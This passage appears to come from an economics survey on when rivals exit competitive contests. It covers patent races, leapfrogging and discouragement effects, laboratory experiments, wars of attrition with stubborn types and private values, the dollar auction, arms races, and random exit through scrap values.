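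So preemption can survive luck in the discovery, but it breaks down when luck in the firms' positions lets a laggard jump ahead. The paper calls this leapfrogging, and its second model allows it by splitting the project into two stages. A firm with less experience may still make the first breakthrough sooner, and the more experienced firm may then be the one to leave. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole find that a late starter with some catching up to do may do one of three things, depending on the costs and success rates. It may leave at the start, work until a particular date and leave then if neither firm has made the first breakthrough, or stay throughout unless the early starter makes that breakthrough before a certain date. The second case gives an exit rule with a deadline, which a rule based only on the score would miss.

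Quitting as soon as a firm falls behind is rational only if the leader can make sure of staying ahead and the two firms could not both profit by racing to the end. If both could profit, even a firm that looks hopelessly behind would stay in the race.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something similar for a race to a finishing line. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival, and when competition does affect it, it does so only in the first stage. Which firm wins depends on how much each values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future and how efficiently each makes progress. An observer of such a race might see a single firm working at a leisurely pace and wrongly conclude that no other firm was interested, when the threat of a fight had kept the others away.

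### Leaving when the lead is large enough

Once luck affects progress, small leads are no longer decisive, but large ones still matter. In *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, Lippman and McCardle (1987) study two firms that spend to gain experience, which makes discovery more likely. How much experience they gain is partly random. When the firms are identical, there is one equilibrium, in which the leader never drops out and the laggard drops out once the lead is significant.

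This is the closest the classic literature comes to justifying the rule "leave when three rounds behind". But a modeller who follows Lippman and McCardle has to derive the size of the gap from the prize, the costs and the pace of learning, and cannot simply pick three. If the prize changes, the gap should change too.

Their second result is that if the firms value the invention differently, or one is more efficient, it can be best for the *leader* to drop out. In a made-up example, a project needs three breakthroughs and is worth 200. Firm A costs 5 a year to run and makes a breakthrough every ten years on average, so working alone it expects a profit of 50. After A's first breakthrough, firm B enters with the same running cost but makes a breakthrough every year on average. A leads, but a second breakthrough would put it in a position worth only about 37, because B would probably still finish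 first. A 0.1 chance a year of gaining 37 does not cover a running cost of 5, so A should leave. An exit rule based only on the number of breakthroughs would keep A in and might remove B, the stronger firm.

Other models from the same year describe how hard competitors work before anyone quits. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, analyse a race with two stages and random success. The leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder if the laggard catches up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) describes the state of a race by the gap between the competitors alone. Again the leader works harder, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

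The reason is that a firm close to the finish gains more from its next success than a firm further back does. In the earlier two-breakthrough race, the first breakthrough only brought a firm closer to the 150 it would receive for the second. The laggard therefore spends less and tends to fall further behind, a pattern known as increasing dominance. This decline can be gradual in these models, so a modeller who replaces it with a sudden exit should check that the laggard's remaining effort was negligible.

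### When the laggard fights back

Doraszelski objects that under both preemption and increasing dominance, the race is effectively over once a firm falls behind, whereas real laggards often try to catch up. In 1998 Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be first to sequence the human genome. The project stepped up its pace and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera, which began as the underdog, completed a draft in 2000 and, by Doraszelski's account, won. He also cites research finding that disk drive firms trailing the industry leader were more inclined to innovate, and that high-end computer firms that fell behind the technological frontier tried to catch up.

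In Doraszelski's model, the knowledge a firm has accumulated still adds to its chance of success when it spends less. A leader can therefore cut spending without much damage to its chances, while a laggard cannot. If each unit of knowledge adds equally to the success rate, the laggard always outspends the leader and the gap closes over time. The same happens in his example with falling returns to knowledge.

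Rising returns complicate this. When each unit of knowledge adds more than the last, a firm with little knowledge has less to gain from a little more, so the laggard may hold back at first. It starts to outspend the leader once it has built up enough knowledge. Doraszelski solved the model by computer for 729 combinations of settings with rising returns. The laggard outspent the leader from every position in only 13 per cent of them, although the gap always closed in 68 per cent.

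The size of the prize also affects how a firm responds when its rival gains ground. In one of Doraszelski's examples, firms cut their spending as the rival's knowledge grows, but when the patent is worth a hundred times as much, they increase it. He found these patterns by computing many cases and doesn't prove them. He discarded about 3 per cent of the cases because the numerical error was too large, and fewer than 1 per cent whose contrary results he attributed to numerical problems.

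A firm that is behind can also fight back and still be likely to lose. In Doraszelski's example, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that firms hold in the long run, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard outspends the leader throughout, but it wins only 14 per cent of the races that end very early and 28 per cent of all races.

Doraszelski's model is limited as a guide to exit rules because its firms cannot choose to leave and, as in Hussain's model, pay no fixed cost to stay in. With a fixed cost, a laggard with little knowledge may leave before it can catch up. Doraszelski also acknowledges that the result depends on current effort and past knowledge adding together. If past knowledge only helps a firm that is still investing, the advantage would tend to move back toward the leader.

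### How much of the prize the firms spend

A laggard that stays in a race but stops trying has much the same effect on it as one that leaves. Economists call the fall in effort after one side gains a lead the discouragement effect. The leader often eases off too, because it no longer needs to work so hard. The lower effort reduces rent dissipation, which is the total spent on competing relative to the value of the prize.

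Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study two players who fight a series of battles in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*. In each battle, both players choose how much effort to spend, and the one that spends more is more likely to win. A rule then determines the overall winner from the sequence of wins and losses. The researchers prove that spending never reaches the full value of the prize in any contest that can end after a finite number of battles. They also ask how close it can get as the contest grows longer.

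Whether a firm that is behind would quit depends on the rules of the contest. Suppose each player's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the spending on that battle, and the first to lead by two wins the prize. Solving the equations of Deng and colleagues for this case shows that each player spends 18 per cent of the prize on a battle when the two are level. After one win, the leader spends 12 per cent and the laggard under 3 per cent, so the leader wins the next battle 81 per cent of the time. Over the whole contest, the two players together spend about 63 per cent of the prize.

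Requiring a lead of three battles, or of a hundred, hardly changes total spending. A longer contest gives the laggard more time to recover, but a laggard who is two battles behind almost stops spending however far off the finish is, so the leader wins the next battle 98 per cent of the time. The player who wins the first battle goes on to win the contest about nine times in ten. Deng and colleagues prove that total spending in contests of this kind stays below a fixed ceiling, which is less than the full prize, whatever lead is required.

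In a contest won by $K$ victories in a row, by contrast, the laggard always has a reason to keep competing, because one defeat erases the leader's whole run and puts the laggard one win ahead. Total spending approaches the value of the prize as $K$ grows.

| $K$ | Spending when the winner needs a lead of $K$ | Spending when the winner needs $K$ wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 68% |
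| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | 87% |
| 10 | 63% | 94% |

Deng and colleagues trace the difference to a property called exchangeability. A contest is exchangeable if only the number of wins and losses matters, not their order. A contest for a lead of $K$ and a race to a fixed number of wins are both exchangeable. A contest for $K$ wins in a row is not, because a player who wins twice and then loses is worse off than one who loses and then wins twice. In an exchangeable contest, an early loss counts fully against the loser for the rest of the contest. Spending therefore stays well below the value of the prize, even when the contest is very long.

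Of the three exit rules in the previous section that have the same form, leaving when three behind and leaving after three losses in total are exchangeable, but leaving after three losses in a row is not. Under chance exit only the last battle counts, so in the example with spending shares the players spend 50 per cent of the prize in total whatever the exit probability, the same as in a single battle.

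Reading these contests as models of exit is an interpretation that the paper does not make. Its players never decide to leave; the contest ends when one of them meets the victory rule. A player one defeat from elimination still expects a small profit, since it can spend very little and might win by luck, so it would stay if it could choose. To treat the victory rule as the loser's exit rule, a modeller must suppose that something binds the loser to it, such as investors who will close the laboratory once it falls a set distance behind. The spending figures then show how firms behave when both know about that commitment, but not why anyone would make it.

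Deng and colleagues also give a general condition under which total spending comes close to the full prize. Each player must almost certainly reach, at some point before the end, a position worth almost nothing to it. Suppose such a position is worth at most 1 per cent of the prize, and each player has at most a 1 per cent chance of never reaching one. A player's expected profit at the start is then at most about 2 per cent of the prize, because it will almost surely pass through a nearly worthless position. Two such players can expect to keep at most about 4 per cent between them, so they spend about 96 per cent or more. The converse also holds, so spending comes close to the full prize only when this condition is met.

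Random resets meet this condition. Suppose the winner needs a large lead, but after each battle the score may return to level with some fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, a leader that still needs twenty wins has only a 12 per cent chance of avoiding a reset over the next twenty battles. Its lead is worth little, so the firm that is behind keeps fighting. For any fixed reset probability, however small, spending approaches the full value of the prize as the required lead grows.

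In a related model, an incumbent's position comes under attack whenever the technology shifts. The paper's examples are Nokia, which lost the phone market to smartphones, and Kodak, which lost photography to digital cameras. If a modeller expects such shifts, an exit rule that removes laggards early will miss the comebacks and much of the spending.

### Laggards in the laboratory

Economists have run races like these with paid volunteers. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, recruited 94 people in Montreal, who played 470 races in pairs. The first to reach 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of experimental money, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. The rules closely followed the 1983 race described above, except that if both players invested in a round, each gained an extra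 point from the other's work. Some races began level and others with one player two or four points ahead.

The prediction is also close to that of the 1983 race. A player two or more points behind should stop investing, and the leader should then buy one point a round. Players who are level should each buy two.

Laggards gave up much later than that. The table shows what they did in each round, according to how far behind they were.

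| Points behind | Bought nothing | Bought one point | Bought two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Players five or more points behind bought nothing in about 94 per cent of rounds. Leaders were also slow to relax. Those two points ahead bought two points 73 per cent of the time, though one would have been enough if the laggard had behaved as predicted. Players who started a race ahead won about 95 per cent of the time, so most chasing failed. In races over the longer distance that began two points apart, the pairs together earned 20 per cent less than they could have, and they would have lost nothing if both players had followed the prediction.

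The broad pattern still fits the theory. Effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for laggards. Choices matched the equilibrium in 62 per cent of rounds, and more often in the second half of each session, once players had some experience.

Two features of the design probably encouraged laggards to stay. A full-effort round cost only 4 per cent of the prize, so even a slim chance that the leader would slacken was enough to justify trying. The extra point also made investing more productive, and players invested more in the round after they gained one. A player who bought nothing had not exited, because they could start again in the next round. A race ended without a winner only if both players bought nothing for three rounds in a row, which happened in at most five of the 470 races. Some of the laggards who "gave up" may only have been waiting to see what the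 leader did.

Earlier experiments supported the theory less. Kassab and Xie report that Daniel Zizzo tested *Racing with Uncertainty* in 2002 and found that leaders did not invest more than laggards, and that investment did not change with the gap as the model predicts. In 2010 Yves Breitmoser, Jonathan Tan and Zizzo ran races with no finish line, in which players could win one prize after another. Players responded less to changes in costs and prizes than the equilibrium predicts. Their behaviour fitted much better with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it.

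That last finding suggests how to model a laggard whose best choice is to leave. Many people will stay when staying costs only slightly more than it is worth, but most will stop when it is clearly a waste of money. A modeller could make the probability of exit rise with the deficit, using the shares of rounds in which Kassab and Xie's laggards bought nothing as first estimates. These shares would overstate how often a laggard leaves for good, because an idle player could come back. They also come from a race in which trying again was cheap.

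## Modelling rivals who hold out in wars of attrition and arms races

In the races of the previous section, a firm quit because its rival was ahead. When neither firm is ahead, both may stay in while losing money, each hoping the other will quit first. This can happen, for instance, in a market that can support only one of them. The standard model is the war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith used in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Economists have since applied it to strikes, lobbying and firms leaving declining industries.

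### Leaving at random as an equilibrium

Suppose firms A and B both want a prize worth 100, and each pays 10 per unit of time while it stays. Neither makes progress, so neither can fall behind, and each decides only when to leave. A firm that leaves gets nothing and stops paying.

Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes, finds the equilibrium by asking when a firm would be equally happy to stay or go. If A stays for a further short time $dt$, it pays $c\,dt$. In that time B leaves with probability $\lambda_B\,dt$, where $\lambda_B$ is B's exit rate, and A then collects the prize $V$. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

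$$\lambda_B V = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_B = \frac{c}{V} = \frac{10}{100} = 0.1.$$

A would never leave first if B's exit rate stayed above 0.1, and would leave at once if it stayed below 0.1. A is willing to leave at random only if B's rate is 0.1, and by the same argument, A's own rate must also be 0.1.

The two firms leave at a combined rate of 0.2, so the race lasts 5 units of time on average. Together they spend 20 per unit of time, so their total spending averages 100. This equals the value of the prize, so rent dissipation is 100 per cent. Each firm expects zero profit from starting the race because staying is always worth the same as leaving, and leaving is worth nothing.

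These are averages, and the length of the race varies widely. The race lasts more than 10 units with probability $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent, and by then even the winner has paid more than the prize is worth. Continuing is still reasonable, because a firm cannot recover the money it has spent whether it stays or quits.

The exit rate is constant, as it was under chance exit in the round-by-round race, but here it depends only on the ratio of the prize to the cost. If a firm's prize and costs both double, neither side's exit rate changes.

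### Why the firm with more at stake usually loses

Now let A value the prize at 200 while B still values it at 100. In the equilibrium where both fight, A's higher valuation does not make it hold out longer.

| | A (prize worth 200) | B (prize worth 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Exit rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of winning | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Expected spending | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Expected profit | 0 | 0 |

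B stays only if A leaves often enough to justify B's running cost of 10, and with a prize of 100 that takes an exit rate of 0.1 from A. A's prize is 200, so B's exit rate has to be only 10/200, or 0.05. Each firm's exit rate keeps the other firm indifferent between staying and leaving, so it depends on the other firm's stakes. Raising A's prize to 1,000 would cut B's exit rate to 0.01, and A would then win only one time in eleven.

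A modeller can't change this result by basing each firm's exit rate on its own stakes, because neither firm would stick to the resulting rates. A's rate would be 0.05 and B's 0.1, so A would win two races in three. But while B leaves at 0.1 per unit, A gains an expected 20 per unit for a cost of 10 and should stay for good. With A leaving at 0.05, B gains an expected 5 per unit for the same cost and should leave immediately.

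The outcome in the table is also wasteful. The fight lasts 6.7 units on average and costs the two firms a total of 133. Two times in three, the firm that values the prize less wins it. If B left at the start, A would get the 200 and neither firm would spend anything. Levin calls the mixed-strategy result strange and suggests that immediate exit by the lower-value firm may be more realistic.

### Too many equilibria

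Immediate exit by B is an equilibrium too. If A plans never to leave, B does best to leave at once, and A has no reason to change its plan because it never has to carry it out. Likewise, if A is convinced that B will never leave, A does best to give up its prize of 200 at once. The model therefore allows a quick win for either firm or a long fight, and the stakes and costs do not determine which occurs.

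Levin rules out a fight that lasts until a known date when one firm runs out of money. That firm would be certain to lose, so it would do better to leave at the start. Its rival would know this and would wait.

A second complaint about random exit is that the firm has no reason of its own to leave at a rate of exactly 0.1. It is indifferent between leaving and staying at every moment, so it would do equally well to stay for ever or leave now. The exact rate matters only for keeping the rival willing to randomise.

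The usual reply is that nobody needs to roll dice. Suppose each firm knows what the prize is worth to itself but not what it is worth to its rival. Each can then choose a definite exit date, and its rival, who can't work out that date, faces what looks like chance. In Levin's version for two similar firms, the exit date $T(v)$ of a firm with value $v$ satisfies

$$T'(v) = \frac{v\,h(v)}{c},$$

where $h(v)$ is the hazard rate of the values: the density of rivals with value $v$ as a share of all those with value $v$ or more. Holding out a little longer costs $c$ per unit of time and beats the rivals whose values are just above $v$.

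Suppose two firms' values for a prize are spread evenly between 0 and 200, and staying in the race costs each firm 10 per unit of time. A firm that values the prize at 50 leaves after 0.75 units, one that values it at 100 after 3.9 and one that values it at 150 after 12.7. The higher-value firm always wins. Total spending averages 67, about half the winner's average value.

If the values are packed closely around 100 instead, the exit date is close to 10 times the natural logarithm of $1/(1-F)$, where $F$ is the share of firms with lower values. The median firm then stays for 6.9 units of time, and a firm at the 90th percentile stays for 23. Across all firms, exit dates follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.1, the same distribution as the random exit in the original model. A modeller can therefore justify the exit rate as a description of a firm's uncertainty about its rival.

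This reply deals with the randomising but not with the number of equilibria. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, showed that wars with private information generally have a continuum of asymmetric equilibria alongside the symmetric one. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, give the case in which values follow an exponential distribution. Multiplying all of one firm's exit dates by any positive number and dividing all of the other's by the same number produces another equilibrium. If that number is 3, one firm holds out nine times as long as a rival that values winning just as much, because both expect it to.

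### Adding a firm that never quits

A common way to settle on one equilibrium is to suppose that each firm has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never leaves, whatever the cost. In Levin's analysis, a firm unsure of its rival's type still expects the rival to leave at the same constant rate as in the model without stubborn types. Only ordinary firms ever leave, so the longer a firm stays, the more likely it is to be stubborn, and an ordinary firm must leave at a rising rate to keep the overall rate constant. Once a firm is sure that its rival is stubborn, it has no reason to stay. The last moment at which an ordinary firm might leave must therefore be the same for both firms, which is possible only if one of them sometimes leaves right at the start.

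Suppose firm A values winning at 200, firm B values it at 100, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn. If neither firm left at once, A's ordinary types would all be gone after 46 units of time, and B's after twice as long. These dates must match in equilibrium, so B leaves at once with probability 0.9. A then wins about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without stubborn types, and the equilibrium is unique. If the chance of stubbornness falls to 0.01 per cent, B leaves at once with probability 0.99. Adding a tiny chance of stubbornness therefore removes the perverse result that the firm with the higher value is more likely to lose.

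Reputation matters as much as the stakes in this version. If A keeps its 1 per cent chance of being stubborn but B's rises to 10 per cent, B's reputation exactly offsets A's higher value and neither firm leaves at the start. If B's chance rises to 20 per cent, A leaves immediately with probability 0.75. A modeller who adds stubborn types must therefore justify how likely each firm is to be stubborn relative to the other, since this can determine who wins.

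Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero object that irrational types abandon game theory's commitment to studying rational players. They also show that the device is mathematically equivalent to a second remedy, a small change in payoffs that makes the winner bear part of the cost of the time it was *prepared* to stay. Both remedies select a single equilibrium only if the possible values have an upper limit. The exponential and Pareto distributions, which applied work often uses, have no upper limit, so a continuum of equilibria remains. Capping the range of values is an easy precaution for anyone building such a model. The paper also describes a 2025 result by Myatt, who gets a single equilibrium by imposing a final deadline. As the deadline moves further into the future, the side that looks weaker concedes at once.

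### When staying might simply pay

A firm may also never leave because its costs are low enough. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) model two firms that each know their own running cost but not their rival's. There is some chance that a firm's cost is so low that it would make money even if it had to share the market forever. Such a firm stays whatever its rival does. Unlike the classic war of attrition, the model has a unique equilibrium, and it doesn't need irrational types.

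The longer both firms remain, the more pessimistic each becomes, because a high-cost rival would have left by now. Each firm leaves when the loss from staying another moment outweighs the expected gain from the shrinking chance that the rival leaves in that moment. *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) tested a simplified version in the laboratory, in which firms earned 100 a second when sharing the market and 400 when alone. Each firm drew its running cost at random from a known range, and in equilibrium firms with higher costs leave earlier.

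If costs range from 95 to 405, fewer than 2 per cent of firms can make money while sharing, and in the model a firm with a cost of 250 should leave after about 30 seconds. If costs range from 40 to 460, about 14 per cent can. Each firm then has more reason to fear that its rival will never leave, so the firm with a cost of 250 should leave after 23 seconds.

Nearly 200 volunteers played 3,800 of these wars over 16 sessions. Exit was final, and each round had a 1 per cent chance of ending every second. Oprea and colleagues concentrated on the second half of each session, when players had some experience, and on rounds long enough for the predicted exit to happen. The higher-cost firm left first in 76 per cent of pairs, the lower-cost firm left first in 18 per cent, and the round ended before either left in 6 per cent. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm left first nearly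 every time. The median gap between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and wars ended sooner with the wider range of costs, as the model predicts. It made no difference whether the experimenters described the costs of staying as losses or as forgone earnings.

That is a good result for a model whose solution no player could have computed. But it is evidence only about wars of attrition with private costs and a single equilibrium, and it doesn't show that people with known and unequal stakes leave at the rates in the earlier table.

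Other experiments fit the theory less well. In *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008), players in wars of attrition systematically gave up too early. In all-pay auctions, where everyone pays their own bid and the highest bid wins, players bid too much, as they had in many earlier studies. Oprea and colleagues mention a three-player experiment from 2004 in which everyone knew everyone's payoffs and, in theory, one particular player should have given in at once. That player did so only 41 per cent of the time. The laggards in the Montreal patent races also stayed too long. Because people err in both directions, a modeller can't correct for human behaviour by adjusting every exit date the same way.

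Takahashi's *Estimating a War of Attrition* (2013) adapts Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms and uses it to study the US cinema industry while demand was falling.

### Several rivals for one prize

AI development, like most industries, has more than two competitors, and a war of attrition changes when there are many. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer analysed this case in 1999, and Levin's notes, which Bulow originally wrote, set out the solution. Values are again private. The outcome depends on whether a firm that leaves still bears some costs until the whole contest ends. Levin's example is a faculty meeting that nobody may leave until five people have volunteered for a committee. Those who have already volunteered must stay, though they may be able to do other work.

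Suppose three firms compete for one prize, with values spread evenly between 0 and 200 as before. A firm pays 10 per unit of time while it competes and 5 per unit after it gives up, until there is a winner. On average, the first firm leaves after 0.8 units and the last two compete for another 5, about six times as long.

In equilibrium, the time firms hold out in the three-firm stage is proportional to what a quitter keeps paying after it leaves. If quitters still pay the full 10, each firm picks its exit date at the start and sticks to it regardless of who else has left. If they pay almost nothing, the weakest firm leaves almost immediately, and nearly all of the contest is between the last two. With many firms and low payments after exit, a modeller should therefore expect the field to fall quickly to two rivals, who then hold out for a long time. A model that gives every firm a constant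 exit rate would spread the departures much more evenly.

Levin shows that when the values are known, no firm can be certain to leave partway through the contest, because it would do better to leave at the start than to spend money staying in and then lose for sure.

### When conditions keep changing

Every version so far holds the cost of staying constant, but real firms face markets that improve and deteriorate. In *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022) let the firms' earnings fluctuate at random while they fight, and let each firm receive a different amount on leaving, perhaps from selling its equipment. Both firms know all of this. When each firm's decision depends only on current conditions, no equilibrium involves random exit, however small the fluctuations or the difference between the firms. Each firm can predict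 exactly when the other will leave, so neither pays to stay in the hope of outlasting the other.

Roughly speaking, each firm would begin to randomise between staying and leaving once conditions were so bad that it would leave even if its rival were certain to stay. A firm with more valuable equipment reaches that point sooner. But each firm needs some chance of the other's departure to make staying worthwhile, so both must randomise under the same conditions. Even a slight difference between the two points therefore rules out random exit.

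Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, call the conclusion that no attrition can happen "unwarranted". Georgiadis and colleagues had considered firms that leave at some rate across a range of conditions. Décamps and colleagues also allow a firm to leave with some probability each time conditions reach one particular level. In the equilibrium they construct, the firm with the less valuable equipment does this at the level where it would leave if its rival were never going to. The other firm stays through that point and leaves for certain if conditions fall to a lower level. Each firm's strategy makes the other willing to follow its own, and the fight can last for some time. The equilibrium still exists when the firms differ, as long as the differences are not too large.

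The model by Décamps and colleagues gives anyone choosing an exit rule a more specific form of random exit than leaving at a constant rate. A firm has a trigger, such as revenue falling to some level, and each time it reaches the trigger it leaves with a certain probability. They also derive two testable predictions. While both firms remain, their share prices should move in opposite directions, and when the randomising firm leaves, the other firm's share price should jump.

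Waiting can also be profitable. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) studies two firms that earn money while they wait but use up a stock, such as old inventory or an unused allocation of AI computing capacity. The firm that moves last suffers a penalty. If each firm must commit to its date in advance, the only symmetric equilibrium has both choosing their dates at random, as in the classic war of attrition, but they must move before the stock runs out.

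### The dollar auction

Escalation between states resembles a war of attrition in which each side chooses how much to increase the losses. The economist Martin Shubik turned this into a parlour game, the dollar auction, in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Early bids of 5 or 10 cents look like a bargain. Once one bidder has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar, the first would lose 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05, so the bidding passes the value of the prize.

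In one equilibrium the bidders randomise whether to stop, as in the war of attrition. Suppose bids rise by 5 cents at a time. A bidder who is 5 cents behind must add 10 cents to get 5 cents ahead, which is worthwhile if the rival then stops at least 10 per cent of the time, however high the bids are. If each bidder stops with probability 0.1 at every turn after the opening bid, the auctioneer collects 95 cents on average. The two bids add up to more than a dollar in 35 per cent of auctions, and the winning bid alone exceeds a dollar in 12 per cent.

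Bidders in that version have unlimited money. In 1986 the game theorist Barry O'Neill solved the auction for two bidders who have equal budgets, know each other's budgets, and may jump to any bid they can afford. For example, suppose each bidder has $2.50, bids are in multiples of 5 cents, and a bidder who would gain nothing by going on stops. The solution can then be found by working down from the budget.

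Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50, the whole budget. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would, if outbid, pay another 95 cents to reach $2.50 and take the dollar. A rival who has bid $1.50 or less would have to pay at least a dollar more to reach $2.50, so it stops. The first bidder to reach $1.55 therefore wins, and the same reasoning applies with $1.55 in place of the budget. A bidder who has bid 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55, while a rival who has bid nothing would have to pay $1.55 for a dollar. So the first bidder opens at 60 cents, the second drops out, and the first makes a profit of 40 cents. An opening bid of 55 cents would fail, because the second bidder could bid 60 cents and the first would then have to pay a dollar more to reach $1.55.

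Escalation never happens in this solution, although the threat of it makes the second bidder leave. In a model of an arms race, this amounts to an exit rule in which one opening move of the right size ends the race. The right size depends oddly on the budget. It is the amount left after subtracting 95 cents from the budget as many times as possible while still leaving something over. With budgets of $2.85, the right opening bid is 95 cents, and with budgets of $2.90, it is 5 cents.

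A small difference between the budgets changes the answer. Suppose the first bidder has $2.50 and the second has $2.45. Whatever the second bids, the first can top it by 5 cents. The second can prevent this only by raising its bid so far that topping it would cost the first a dollar, but a raise that large would cost the second at least a dollar too. The richer bidder can therefore win with an opening bid of 5 cents.

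If the budgets are unknown, neither bidder can tell which bids are safe, and the contest becomes a war of attrition again, in which each side waits to find out what the other can afford. Stańczak and Struski list several models of wars in which each side pays to stay from a limited fund and must concede when it runs out. When the funds are public, Levin's argument about known deadlines applies to all of these models, because the side that will run out first should leave at once. A long and costly arms race between rational rivals therefore suggests that each is unsure about the other's resources or resolve.

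The solution also fails if a bidder is spiteful enough. After the 60-cent opening, the second bidder could jump to $1.55 and win. This would cost it 55 cents overall and turn the opener's 40-cent profit into a 60-cent loss, a swing of a dollar. A bidder willing to give up more than 55 cents to take a dollar from its rival will do this, and the opener will stop because going on would cost more than the dollar is worth. A trader is unlikely to feel that way about a competitor, but a general staff that measures its strength against one neighbour might.

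### Why states may not leave as firms do

Losing an arms race may be much worse than never having competed, because the loser must live beside an armed rival. In a war of attrition, the prize is the difference between winning and losing. If winning is worth 100 and losing costs 100, each side has 200 at stake. If competing costs each side 10 per unit of time, each quits at a rate of 0.05, compared with 0.1 if losing cost nothing. The contest lasts 10 units on average, and the two sides together spend an average of 200, twice what the winner gains. Each side expects to end up 100 worse off, the same loss as conceding at the start.

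Firms in these models can lose only by giving up. Asako points out that most models of wars of attrition likewise leave out the possibility that one side defeats the other. Suppose that in the original race, with a prize of 100, each side has a 0.04 chance per unit of time of knocking the other out, and that being knocked out is no worse than leaving. Staying is now worth more, so each rival's exit rate only has to be 0.06 to keep the other indifferent between staying and leaving. Contests last as long as before on average, but 40 per cent end in defeat instead of concession. If the chance of a knockout rises above 0.1 per unit of time, staying is better than leaving even against a rival that will never leave, so neither side concedes.

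States can also stop fighting without any of them leaving the contest. In *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, Agastya and McAfee (2006) ask why the weaker side doesn't concede at once, and answer with a model in which a side must win a series of battles to win the war. The model has two kinds of steady equilibrium. In one, the sides fight to the finish, and in the other, they stop fighting but both remain in place. A model in which the only alternative to racing is permanent exit leaves out the second outcome, which is arguably the goal of an arms-control agreement.

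A severe penalty for losing may reverse the discouragement effect. Gelder showed in 2014 that a player who falls behind may then drastically outperform the leader, as summarised by Deng and colleagues. The size of the penalty isn't enough to explain this by itself. In a simple best-of-three contest, each side's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the spending on it. If winning is worth 100 and losing carries no penalty, the side that lost the first battle spends 4.7 on the second, the leader spends 14.1, and the trailing side wins that battle a quarter of the time. If losing instead carries a penalty of 400, both sides spend five times as much, 23.4 and 70.3, and the trailing side still wins only a quarter of the time.

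A laggard that values delay highly enough can become the favourite in the second battle. Suppose that both sides care only half as much about anything that happens one battle later. Winning the second battle then matters a great deal to the laggard because it postpones a possible loss of 400. The leader has less reason to hurry, because some of what it stands to lose is also further off. The laggard spends 65 to the leader's 59 and wins the second battle slightly more than half the time. Halving the weight of the future at each battle is extreme, and with a milder discount the laggard in this example remains the underdog. Still, a government that expects to fall if it loses may value delay that highly, and a rule that removes the laggard after its first defeat would then remove it just before it fought hardest.

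## Letting firms exit by chance as an assumption

In a war of attrition, the players choose to leave at random, and the prize and the costs determine how often they do it. A modeller can instead assume that firms leave because of chance events the model doesn't explain, such as an owner's death, a lawsuit or a good offer for the building. Economists who study whole industries do this routinely, partly because such models are much easier to solve, but they have to assume how often these events happen and which firms they affect.

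### One exit rate for every firm

In the simplest version, every firm exits at the same rate $\eta$, whatever its position. With $\eta = 0.05$ a year, firms last 20 years on average and 61 per cent survive the first ten. Unlike firms that leave with probability $h$ after a loss, these firms can leave at any time, including just after a win.

A fixed exit rate changes firms' behaviour before any of them exit, because it makes future profits worth less. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a firm that will earn 10 a year for ever is worth 200. If it also has a 0.05 chance per year of exiting with nothing, it is worth 100, the same as if the interest rate were 10 per cent.

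Random exit can have little effect on a race. In the earlier one-breakthrough patent race with a prize of 100, if each firm leaves at a rate of 0.05 a year, both firms still do best to work fast. In one race in five, a firm leaves before the discovery and the other then slows down. In one race in fifteen, both firms leave and there is no discovery. Each firm's expected profit falls only from 20 to 19.3, because the chance that its rival leaves first nearly offsets its own risk of leaving.

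### Offers to close

Random scrap values make a firm's exit probability depend on how well it is doing. A scrap value is what a firm would receive by closing, perhaps from selling its equipment. In each round, every firm privately learns its scrap value for that round and leaves if that value is higher than its continuation value, which is what it expects to gain by staying.

Suppose scrap values fall evenly between 0 and 100, and a firm's continuation value is 70. The firm leaves if it draws more than 70, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If its rival then wins a round and the continuation value drops to 55, the exit probability rises to 45 per cent. A second loss that takes the continuation value to 40 raises it to 60 per cent. In general,

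$$\Pr(\text{exit}) = 1 - F(C),$$

where $C$ is the continuation value and $F(C)$ is the probability of a scrap value of $C$ or less. The modeller supplies one distribution, and the model then gives an exit probability for every position in the race.

The continuation value includes the prospect of better offers later. Suppose that a firm's circumstances stay the same from round to round, that it earns $\pi$ in each round, and that money received one round later is worth 0.9 as much. Before seeing its next offer, the firm expects the average of whichever is larger, the offer or $C$, which works out at $50 + C^2/200$. So

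$$C = \pi + 0.9\left(50 + \frac{C^2}{200}\right).$$

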